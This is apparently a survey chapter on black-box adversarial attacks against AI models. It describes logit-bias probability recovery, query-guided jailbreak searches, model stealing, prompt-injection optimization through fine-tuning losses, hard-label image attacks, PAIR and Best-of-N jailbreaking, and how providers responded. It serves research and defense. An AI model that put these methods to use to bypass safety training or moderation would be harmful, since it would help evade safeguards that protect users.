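*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) builds on GCG, which uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. GCG then chooses among them using only the loss, a sum of log probabilities that an API may return. The researchers therefore used a small open model to make the shortlist and the target model to choose from it. In each round, they computed the open model's loss for 8,192 altered prompts and sent the best 32 to the target.

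At the time, OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, and the tokens an attacker wants are rarely among them. But it also offered logit bias, a setting that adds a number b to a token's logit, or raw score. A large enough b pushes any token into the top five. The attacker reads the inflated probability q and works out the true one:

p = q / [eᵇ × (1 − q) + q]

For example, a bias of 6.9 raises a token's probability from its true value of 0.1% to about 50%, and the formula converts that back to 0.1%.

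Hayase and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output each of 574 harmful strings word for word. They succeeded for 79.6% of the strings at a cost of up to 10 cents each, and for 86.0% at up to 20 cents. Most failures involved strings longer than the 20-token prompt. With 40-token prompts, they got all 39 of the long strings that had failed, at an average cost of 41 cents each.

In a comparison between two sizes of Vicuna, prompts optimized only on the larger model never made the smaller one output the exact strings the attacker wanted. When the attacker instead used the larger model to shortlist candidate prompts and the smaller model's own loss to choose among them, the success rate rose to 38.8%. As with images, transfer works worst when the attacker needs one exact output, which is also when numbers from the target help most.

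However, the search on GPT-3.5 depended heavily on its starting point. A well-chosen first prompt produced 28% of the strings before any search. Starting from random prompts, the attack succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings. The API's replies also varied, and about 90% of the successful prompts worked again on a second try.

On Vicuna, Hayase and colleagues replaced the shortlist from another model with random tokens and concentrated each round on one promising position. This version used no gradients, yet it needed fewer loss evaluations than the original GCG to reach the same success rate. That agrees with the later RAILS results, in which random replacement did about as well as GCG. Hayase and colleagues also used the scores that OpenAI's content moderation service returned to search for inputs it would not flag, and they evaded it almost every time.

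In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used a simpler search than Square Attack's on chatbots. They wrote a prompt by hand and added a 25-token suffix, then changed a few neighboring tokens in the suffix at a time. They kept a change if it raised the log probability that the reply would begin with a word of agreement. For hard requests, they started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request.

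They tested 50 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak as successful only if GPT-4, as judge, gave the reply the highest score. On GPT-4 Turbo, the handwritten prompt worked for 28% of the requests by itself and 96% with the search. The same prompt never worked on GPT-4o, and adding the search hardly helped. A prompt rewritten for GPT-4o worked for 72% of the requests by itself and 100% with the search. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with all 50 requests without any search. The wording of the prompt therefore mattered at least as much as the numbers. Some of the improvement may also have come from making more attempts, since the search could run for 10,000 rounds and restart up to ten times.

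Noise in the API made the search harder but didn't stop it. GPT-4 Turbo returned different log probabilities for identical queries, even with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. Hayase and colleagues measured a similar effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and found that it seldom mattered. For one prompt, the loss varied by about 0.07 between queries, while the losses of the best and worst prompts they kept usually differed by at least 3.

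Anthropic's API returned no log probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run the search on Claude. Instead, they sent Claude a suffix they had optimized on GPT-4. Combined with the handwritten prompt, it succeeded for 100% of the requests on Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% on Claude 3 Haiku and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for none on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. A company that withholds log probabilities can therefore still be vulnerable to attacks optimized on a competitor's model whose API returns them. Anthropic also let developers write the first words of Claude's reply, which removed the need for any search. The judge scored attacks using this feature as successful for all 50 requests on every Claude model the researchers tested, but it wrongly counted several replies from Claude 2.1 as successes.

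Researchers still design attacks for APIs that return log probabilities. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) searches for readable prompts, which are harder for filters to spot than gibberish. A diffusion language model, which fills in masked words, proposes replacements, and the attack uses the target's loss to choose which to keep. This assumes the attacker can get the log probability of any continuation. OpenAI's API doesn't offer that, since it returns log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. In early 2025, a few smaller providers, including Cohere, did return them for the whole vocabulary.

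*Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters the choice of tokens instead of the prompt. The attacker trains a small model to predict which replies the target's safety training rewarded. Then, as the target writes, the attacker shifts its probabilities away from tokens the small model rates as safe. On one set of harmful requests, the share of replies with no standard refusal phrase was 85.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 67.7% for Gemma 7B and 46.3% for Qwen2.5 7B.

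Those rates overstate the danger. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how badly a reply violated safety rules, Llama averaged 3.0 and the other two about 1.5, so many of the replies that weren't refusals were not very harmful. Qian and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-4o, using the log probabilities its API exposes. Most of the commercial models targeted in this line of work, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, so there is little evidence on current models.

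### What the outputs reveal about the model

An attacker who collects enough log probabilities can learn some facts about the model itself. A language model's last layer takes a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, and turns it into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden state

W is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns, where h is the model's hidden dimension. The vocabulary is much larger than h. For example, one version of Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096.

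The hidden dimension limits which logits a model can output. Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and the rows of its output matrix W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit is then always the sum of the first two. An attacker who sees only the logits (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, −1, 4) can infer that the hidden dimension is 2 because all three lists lie in a plane through the origin. For a real model, the attacker keeps collecting lists of logits and counts how many are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The count stops growing when it reaches the hidden dimension, h.

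An attacker can also use the same lists to recover W × G, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix. They can't recover W itself, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, if the model doubled every number in its hidden state and halved every weight in W, its outputs would not change.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, carried this out on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. To get complete lists of logits from an API that returned only five log probabilities, they used logit bias to bring four new tokens at a time into the top five, next to a token they already knew. These were the costs in queries:

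| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the last layer only for ada and babbage. Once they allowed for the unknown G, their copies were nearly identical to the originals.

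Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak and published an estimate for a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities for under $1,000. The number of independent lists appeared to level off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data could only make the number look larger. OpenAI has not confirmed this. They also inferred from the dimension that the model probably had around seven billion active weights, but their measurements support that figure even less directly.

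Finlayson and colleagues considered the leak useful to customers because the space in which a model's outputs lie is a kind of signature. If a provider changes a hidden instruction at the start of every prompt, the outputs change but the space does not, whereas retraining the whole model changes both. A customer who has recorded the space can therefore detect an unannounced update, or check whether a company is selling someone else's open model as its own.

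An attacker who has only the last layer cannot compute input gradients. The last layer shows how the logits change with the final hidden state, but the attacker also needs to know how that state changes with the prompt, which depends on every earlier layer. In the 4,096-dimensional LLaMA model, the last layer has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, because the earlier layers are not linear.

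They did find that an outsider could in principle determine the last layer more precisely. Many models rescale the final hidden state to a fixed length, so all hidden states lie on a sphere and all logits lie on a stretched sphere. Fitting that shape would narrow the unknown G to a rotation or reflection, but the researchers had no efficient way to do it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that the outputs can also reveal a narrow layer beneath the last one, though knowing a layer's width still leaves an attacker far from having its weights.

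### Losses from a fine-tuning service

A company can withhold log probabilities from its main API and still return similar numbers through its fine-tuning service. These services usually report the training loss so that customers can tell whether the training is working. For a language model, this loss is essentially the number that GCG and related attacks try to lower.

Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used the losses from Google's Gemini fine-tuning service to improve prompt injections. They submitted many versions of an injected instruction as training examples, each paired with the reply they wanted, and chose training settings that left the model practically unchanged. The losses then measured, in effect, how close each version came to succeeding. The losses ranked the versions imperfectly and included a component that the researchers couldn't explain, but were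 still good enough to guide a random search.

The test used 40 prompt injections from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests published by Meta. Most were instructions hidden in material such as web pages or code that a user had asked Gemini to process. The researchers also ran the search with random numbers in place of the losses, to see how much the losses contributed:

| Version of each injection | Success on Gemini 1.0 Pro | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash |
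|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search guided by training losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

About half of the improvement came from trying many versions and keeping the best one, which needs no numbers from the API. Using the losses added about 21 percentage points on each model. Few studies of score-guided attacks include a test like this, and without one, researchers can easily attribute gains to the scores that actually came from repeated attempts.

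The attack was slow but almost free. Each injection required 90 fine-tuning jobs, which took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time, and all the other queries together cost less than $10. The attack seldom worked when the injected instruction was meant to send the user to a fake password page. Injections optimized on Gemini 1.0 Pro succeeded 86.5% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 82.5% for those from the random-number search, so the losses made little difference there.

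### How providers responded

OpenAI, Google and others have since withdrawn many of these numbers, or made them less useful to attackers. Each change also took something away from developers:

| Date | Change | What developers lost |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2023 | OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for the tokens in a prompt | A direct way to measure how likely a model finds a given text |
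| March 2024 | OpenAI stopped letting logit bias affect the list of log probabilities it returns | Probabilities for tokens outside the likeliest few |
| April 2025 | Google restricted the settings of Gemini's fine-tuning service | Very small training steps, and losses for individual examples |
| By late 2026 | OpenAI and Google stopped returning log probabilities for several of their newer models | A numerical measure of the model's confidence |

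Carlini and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google before publishing their work, and both companies changed their APIs in response. After OpenAI's March 2024 change, customers can still use logit bias to influence the reply and see log probabilities, but they can't use the bias to bring other tokens onto the list of log probabilities.

This made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. An attacker can still work out a token's logit from the text alone, by raising the token's bias until the model outputs it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this takes 800,000 queries for one full list of probabilities, compared with 25,000 before. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cost of mapping the output space would rise from about $500 to $16,000. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack, as far as they knew. But developers use it to block unwanted words and to steer a model's output,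 and Finlayson and colleagues thought removing it could seriously reduce the API's usefulness. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still let developers block words.

The change made Hayase and colleagues' jailbreak search much more expensive, because it needed the probability of every token in a chosen string. It had less effect on Andriushchenko and colleagues' search, which needed the probability of only one word of agreement, and a well-worded prompt could usually get that word into the top 20. The GPT-4o model they jailbroke is from May 2024, two months after the change.

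Withholding log probabilities completely stops that search. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol return none, and neither do Claude models reached through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible route or, apparently, Google's Gemini 3.X models. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can still return them, so an attacker could run the search on one of those and send the result to Astra, much as Andriushchenko and colleagues took suffixes from GPT-4 and sent them to Claude. That might work fairly well, since attacks tend to transfer better between related models.

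Full probabilities also help competitors distill a model, so companies may have set these limits for commercial reasons as well as for security.

Google blocked the fine-tuning attack in early April 2025, less than five months after Labunets and colleagues reported it. It disallowed training steps so small that they leave the model unchanged, and made the service combine at least four examples in each reported loss, so an attacker can no longer tell which example a loss belongs to. Labunets and colleagues noted that other companies' services offered similar settings and might be open to the same attack. They added that such restrictions make a service less useful, because developers need fine control over training for legitimate work.

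Developers have no good substitute for some uses of the log probabilities they lost. Someone who used them to decide which answers a person should check can instead ask the model how confident it is, but Zhang and colleagues found that models are bad at stating this. Customers also lost the most direct way to audit a hosted model, so it is much harder for them to tell whether a company has quietly replaced the model they are paying for.

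## What can an attacker do with bare answers?

Score-based attacks depend on the score changing slightly whenever the input does. Many services return only a label, text or a refusal, and these stay the same after almost any small change to the input. Decision-based attacks, also called hard-label attacks, use only these answers.

A toy model that classifies pictures with only two input values shows the difficulty. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes an attacker makes to those values. The model labels the picture "dog" if 2x₁ + x₂ is below 10, and "cat" otherwise. The original picture is at (0, 0), and the nearest "cat" point is (4, 2), about 4.5 away. An attacker who could see the value of 2x₁ + x₂ would learn from tiny changes that raising x₁ helps twice as much as raising x₂. An attacker who sees only the label gets "dog" for every change shorter than 4.5, and learns nothing about which way to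 go. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) explains that labels flip only near the decision boundary, so the function the attacker wants to optimize is discontinuous. Unlike a score, which changes gradually, this function has jumps.

Random changes move a model's score far less than well-chosen changes of the same size, so an attacker who makes small random changes to a real photograph will nearly always get the same label back.

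### Starting from the wrong side

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, turned the search around. Their Boundary Attack starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, however different it looks, and brings it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. If any wrong label will do, the starting picture can be random noise. If the attacker wants the label "cat", it can be any photograph of a cat. The attack then repeats these steps:

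1. Take a small random step, then adjust it so that the picture is as far from the original as before. The picture has now moved sideways.
2. Query the model. If the original label has come back, undo the step.
3. Otherwise, take a small step straight toward the original and query again. Keep the new picture if its label is still wrong.

In the toy model, suppose the attacker has reached (0, 10), on the boundary. A sideways step to (1, 9.95) keeps the label "cat", because 2 + 9.95 is more than 10. Moving a tenth of the way toward the original then gives (0.9, 8.96), which is still "cat", and reduces the distance from the original from 10 to 9. A sideways step the other way, to (−1, 9.95), would have changed the label back to "dog", and the attacker would have undone it.

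Near a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are so long that the boundary curves noticeably within them, and the attack shortens them. It adjusts the inward steps similarly. These must shrink as the picture nears the closest point it can reach, and the attack ends when they are close to zero.

Brendel and colleagues tested this on 250 photographs. On ResNet-50, a typical input value in the final pictures differed from the original by about 0.03% of the brightness range. DeepFool, a strong gradient attack, made changes of about the same size, and those from the fast gradient sign method were three times as large.

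The Boundary Attack needed many queries. In a count over 20 photographs, it ran the network forward 1.2 million times per picture, while DeepFool, which uses the model's gradients, ran it forward about 7 times and backward about 37 times. At a tenth of a cent per query, the Boundary Attack would cost $1,200 for one picture. Most of its queries went into shrinking changes that people could already no longer see. One targeted attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and gradually changed it to look like a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would have seen only the cat, while the model still answered "Dalmatian".

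The researchers also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities. They used only the top name in each reply, although the service also returned scores. These models were harder to fool than the standard test networks. A few of the altered pictures were as close to the originals as in the main experiment, but in most, a typical pixel value changed by 3% to 10% of the brightness range, which left slightly visible noise in some. The paper shows five successes for each model and gives no success rate.

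### Finding which way the boundary faces

When a sideways step fails, the Boundary Attack throws it away. But the failure contains information, because it tells the attacker that the boundary lies in that direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed an attack that uses the failures as well. Each round has three parts:

1. Bisect between the current picture and the original to find a point just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
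2. Make many tiny random changes there, record the label after each, and combine the answers into an estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction that points straight across it.
3. Step along the normal, deeper into the wrong-label region. If the step lands on the original label, halve it until it doesn't.

The estimate in the second part is

normal at x ≈ average over directions u of [φ(x + δu) − φ̄] × u

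Here u is a random direction of length 1 and δ is the size of the tiny change. The answer φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is the original, and φ̄ is the average of the answers. The formula adds directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracts those that lead back to the original label.

Subtracting φ̄ corrects for the bisection, which always stops slightly on the wrong-label side. If it stopped so far into that side that every answer was +1, the answers would give no information about the boundary. A plain average would then just average the random directions and return a meaningless result, while subtracting φ̄ would make the estimate zero.

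In the toy model, suppose the attacker starts at (0, 20). One bisection query finds the boundary at (0, 10). The attacker then tries a tiny change in each of four directions. Raising x₁ or x₂ gives "cat", and lowering either gives "dog". The estimate is

[(1, 0) + (0, 1) − (−1, 0) − (0, −1)] / 4 = (0.5, 0.5)

The true normal points along (2, 1), so the estimate is 18 degrees off. In the first round, the attack takes a step as long as the current distance, which leads to (7.1, 17.1). This point is farther from the original, but bisecting along the path back finds the boundary at (2.3, 5.5), which reduces the distance from 10 to 5.9. A second round, with a shorter step, reduces it to 5.3. The smallest possible distance is 4.5. If the attacker always tried the same four directions, the error would never change and the attack would stall at 4.7. New random directions in each round give different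 errors, which tend to cancel.

For a 224 × 224 color picture, each bisection takes about 26 queries at the recommended precision. The first estimate of the normal takes 100 queries, and later estimates take more.

### How much is a yes-or-no answer worth?

An answer of "cat" or "dog" seems far less useful than a probability with 32 bits, but close to the boundary the difference is small. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for the quality of an estimate made from q yes-or-no answers, one for each of q random directions at right angles to one another:

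expected squared cosine = [1 + (2/π)(q − 1)] / d

where d is the number of input values. With exact measurements of the slope in each direction, the corresponding value is q/d. Since 2/π is about 0.64, a yes-or-no answer is worth nearly two-thirds as much as an exact measurement. With 100 directions and 150,528 input values, the expected cosine is about 0.021 from yes-or-no answers and 0.026 from exact slopes. The sign of each slope carries most of the useful information, and the attacker loses only its size.

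This holds only at the boundary, and only if the changes are small enough that the boundary is roughly flat over that distance. The attacker has to use queries on bisection to reach the boundary, and again to return to it after every step. An attacker who sees scores can start from the original picture and doesn't need to use any queries to find the boundary.

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on 100 photographs and a ResNet-50 network. The table converts their median distances into the change in a typical input value, in brightness levels out of 255:

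| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 24.2 | 21.0 | 1.8 |
| Any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| One chosen label | Boundary Attack | 57.5 | 54.5 | 26.9 |
| One chosen label | HopSkipJump | 47.3 | 25.5 | 7.2 |

HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Targeted attacks were again much harder. A strong white-box attack reached a chosen label with changes of about 0.6 levels, while HopSkipJump still needed larger changes after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that a targeted search can get stuck because it starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class.

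These counts may be too low for a real service. At the distance HopSkipJump typically reached after 1,000 queries, its tiny changes, at the recommended size, move each input value by about 0.00004 of a brightness level. The researchers ran the network themselves and could give it such values directly. A service that accepts ordinary image files, which store whole brightness levels, would round away nearly all of each change. The attacker would need much larger changes, and the boundary might bend over that distance.

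### Spending fewer queries

Later attacks look for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the original picture. Measuring that distance precisely takes a bisection, which needs several queries, but checking whether a new direction is better than the current one takes only one. The attacker moves the current distance from the original picture in the new direction and asks for the label. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction.

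Xu and colleagues made this search faster by adding momentum, so that each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. One version also draws its random directions from coarse pictures of 56 × 56 pixels. That leaves 9,408 values to search instead of 268,203, which helps because the formula above divides by the number of values, though only if much of the gradient shows up at the coarse scale. Another version adds gradients from two surrogate models to the set of directions it tries. These are the average changes to a typical input value on 1,000 photographs and an Inception-v4 network, again in brightness levels:

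| Attack | Any wrong label, 2,000 queries | Any wrong label, 10,000 queries | Chosen label, 2,000 queries | Chosen label, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 21.9 | 5.7 | 38.9 | 9.6 |
| Momentum, coarse directions | 12.3 | 1.9 | 29.1 | 3.6 |
| Momentum, two surrogates | 4.9 | 1.5 | 21.6 | 6.1 |

(HopSkipJump looks worse here than in the previous table partly because these are averages, which a few difficult pictures can raise, and the network is different.)

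Surrogates helped most when the attacker had few queries and would accept any wrong label. When the attacker wanted a specific label, the coarse search without surrogates started out behind but was ahead after 20,000 queries. That fits the earlier finding that targeted changes carry over from one network to another much less often. Surrogates helped more against CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. With 10,000 queries, the attack kept the typical change under about 8 levels for 30.7% of pictures without surrogates and 78.8% with two.

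Other attacks apply when the limit is on each input value separately. As in the fast gradient sign method, the attacker mainly needs to know whether to raise or lower each value. An attack called RayS starts by raising every value, flips the signs in half of the picture, and keeps the flip if the boundary comes closer. It then does the same with quarters, eighths and so on. This works because neighboring pixels often have gradients with the same sign. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a bound that shows why flipping whole blocks helps. For a picture with only 3,072 values, an attacker might have to draw about 15 trillion random sign patterns for an even chance of finding one whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1. Their own attack chooses its first pattern from the frequencies in the original picture, which requires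 no queries, and flips regions that follow that pattern.

Researchers are now applying answer-only attacks to models that reply in text. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) reports results fairly close to those of attacks with partial access to the model. Its targets include LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2, small open models from 2023.

### What gets in the way

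Defenses that only make the gradient useless do little against these attacks, which never use it. Brendel and colleagues tried their Boundary Attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, which flattens the gradient almost to zero. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded. Compared with undefended networks, it needed only slightly larger changes to images of digits and changes about one and a half times as large to small color photographs.

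Adversarial training resisted attack much better. HopSkipJump fooled an adversarially trained digit classifier on 11.0% of pictures with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for a multistep gradient attack under the same limit. These similar rates suggest that the classifier's resistance was real and did not come from a hidden gradient.

Random answers disrupt bisection because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. Chen and colleagues had this problem when they attacked a classifier that takes a majority vote over randomly shifted copies of each picture. With a less precise bisection, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 82% of digits with 2,000 queries. An API that samples its replies would probably slow an attacker down in the same way.

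All these attacks need many queries close to the boundary. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator could limit such queries, or return "unknown" whenever the model has low confidence, which would widen the boundary into a band. Honest users with unclear photographs would then get "unknown" too. An operator could also monitor for long runs of similar queries.

A safety classifier that replies only with allow or block gives an attacker even less information than an image label does. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had defeated two deployed safety classifiers using only such replies. The attacks took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries and cost a few hundred dollars each.

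### Asking the model to compare

A chatbot can answer questions about its input, so an attacker can try to get the missing score by asking for it. Zhang and colleagues first tested a direct request. They ran Square Attack on a photograph, using the real scores of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose internal numbers they could read. At each step they also asked the model to rate, from 1 to 100, its confidence that the object was there. The ratings were nearly always 0, 5 or 95. They stayed the same while the real score changed gradually, so an attacker guided by them would miss small progress, just like one who saw only labels. For jailbreaks, models often refused to give a rating at all.

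Asking the model to compare two versions of the picture worked better. The attacker asks which is less likely to contain the object and runs Square Attack using the answers in place of scores. The researchers checked the answers against Qwen's real scores and found that the model sometimes chose a worse version, but only when the two were nearly equal. More often it missed an improvement, which wastes a query but does no damage, since the search only discards a useful change.

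Such a comparison can be informative anywhere, unlike a label. In the toy model, two pictures far from the boundary both get the label "dog", but a model that sees both at once may still be able to tell which looks less like a dog.

The main experiment used 57 ImageNet photographs that all ten models recognized correctly. An attack counted as successful if the model answered that the object was not in the altered photograph. Each attack could make up to 1,000 queries and change each input value by up to 32 of 255 levels, more than twice the limit in the Square Attack tests. Changes this large are visible, and GPT-5 mini's explanation of one of its choices mentioned a purple square over the fish in the picture.

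For the transfer attacks, the researchers computed pictures on three open CLIP models. They also tried using those pictures as the starting point for the comparison search. The last column shows the success rate when the search used real log probabilities instead of comparisons, without any help from transfer:

| Model | Comparisons only | Transfer only | Transfer, then comparisons | Log probabilities |
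|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% | not available |
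| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% | not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | not available |

Comparisons alone fooled Claude Opus 4 on 15 pictures and transfer alone on 18, but transfer followed by comparisons fooled it on 37. Neither method alone had worked on at least four of those. The combination probably works better because a transferred picture often stops just short of the boundary, and the comparisons then move it across. On GPT-4o mini, transfer alone worked on 53 of the 57 pictures, and comparisons added only one more. Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models process pictures in much the same way as the open CLIP models, which would make the CLIP models unusually good surrogates.

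### Are more capable models easier to attack this way?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to attacks that use their comparisons, because better comparisons give the attacker better guidance. The Qwen results fit this well, with the success rate of comparisons rising from 5.3% to 47.4% with model size. The smallest model was no use as a guide because it chose the first picture even when the researchers swapped the order.

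The log probability column helps to separate how well a model compares pictures from how easily altered pictures fool it, which the claim conflates. When log probabilities guided the search, the largest Qwen model was harder to fool than the two smaller ones. Its greater vulnerability when its own comparisons guide the search therefore probably comes from comparing pictures better, as the researchers say, and not from weaker vision.

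Outside the Qwen family, the evidence is thin or points the other way. The results for the two Llama models differ by one picture. Comparisons also worked better than log probabilities on the larger Llama, which is odd, because real scores should guide a search at least as well. The search with log probabilities may have worked badly on that model. GPT-5 mini was harder to fool than the older GPT-4o mini by nine pictures out of 57, a gap that could be chance. Among the Claude models, Haiku 3.5, the least capable, was the easiest to fool.

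The same paper's results on text are also mixed. Prompt injections guided by comparisons succeeded more often on GPT-4o mini (87.5%) than on the more capable GPT-4o (75.0%), but less often on Claude Haiku 3.5 (55.4%) than on Claude Sonnet 3.7 (62.5%). The researchers had given the two smaller models extra defensive instructions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of capability. Jailbreaks succeeded on all 50 requests with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and on 40% with its successor, Sonnet 4. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that more capable models tend to be slightly more robust to jailbreaks, but attributes the large improvements to companies' investment in safeguards.

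These results suggest that an attacker can use a model's answers to guide an attack only if the model is capable enough to compare two inputs. Beyond that point, its safety training and the robustness of its vision seem to matter more than its general ability. Developers can train a model to refuse these comparisons. GPT-4o mini refused them in the jailbreak tests, which left the attacker with no signal. But people often ask chatbots to compare two pictures or drafts, so a model that refused too readily would be less useful.

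## How well do attacks written in ordinary language work?

A chatbot's reply usually gives an attacker more information than an image classifier's label, which doesn't show why the classifier chose it. A refusal often includes a reason, and a partial answer shows which part of the request the model would answer. If a homework chatbot declines to give a solution because the pupil hasn't attempted the problem, the pupil knows what to change in the next message. The pupil can choose the next version of the input using only the text of the reply, without the gradient that GCG needs. Another language model can also revise the input this way.

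### An attacker, a target and a judge

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, automated this with a method called PAIR, which works as follows:

1. An attacker model, which has been told the goal, writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge model decides whether the reply is a successful jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model rereads the prompt, the reply and the verdict, notes what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

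The attacker model receives the whole history, while the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation. The researchers ran 30 of these loops in parallel for up to three rounds each, so an attack used at most 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.1. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took an average of 24 queries. GCG succeeded on 56% of the requests against Vicuna and used about 256,000 evaluations of the model per request.

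PAIR runs 30 loops of only three rounds each, so it relies heavily on trying many different openings. Other work gives the attacker more time to adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had attacker models try to manipulate AI agents in 21 scenarios. They found that the first message, written before the attacker had seen any reply, worked at most 1% of the time. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), four reasoning models each held ten-turn conversations with nine target models. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini jailbroke a range of widely used models. Qwen3 235B mostly failed because it often explained its strategy to the model it was attacking.

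All such results depend on the judge. Chao and colleagues chose one that rarely mistook a harmless reply for a jailbreak, but it missed 47% of real jailbreaks in a check against human experts, so PAIR's success rates are probably too low. Other judges count too many replies as jailbreaks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested an attack that repeats the same request unchanged. Its success rate was 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model assessed the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

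### Repeating a request with random changes

The attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses no attacker model. A program makes small random changes to the characters of a request, sends it, and repeats this until a judge model detects a harmful answer. With up to 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89% of 159 requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude complied with only one of the requests (0.6%) when asked once in plain words. With 100 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 41% for Claude and 50% for GPT-4o, at a cost of $9 for GPT-4o.

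The method relies more on chance than on any particular weakness. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. The random changes still mattered, because with 500 tries they produced a success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of repeating the unaltered request, depending on the model.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with a power law, where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants for each model:

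−log(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ

The two figures for Claude, 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, give b a value of about 0.28. On that curve, 100,000 tries would succeed for about 88% of requests.

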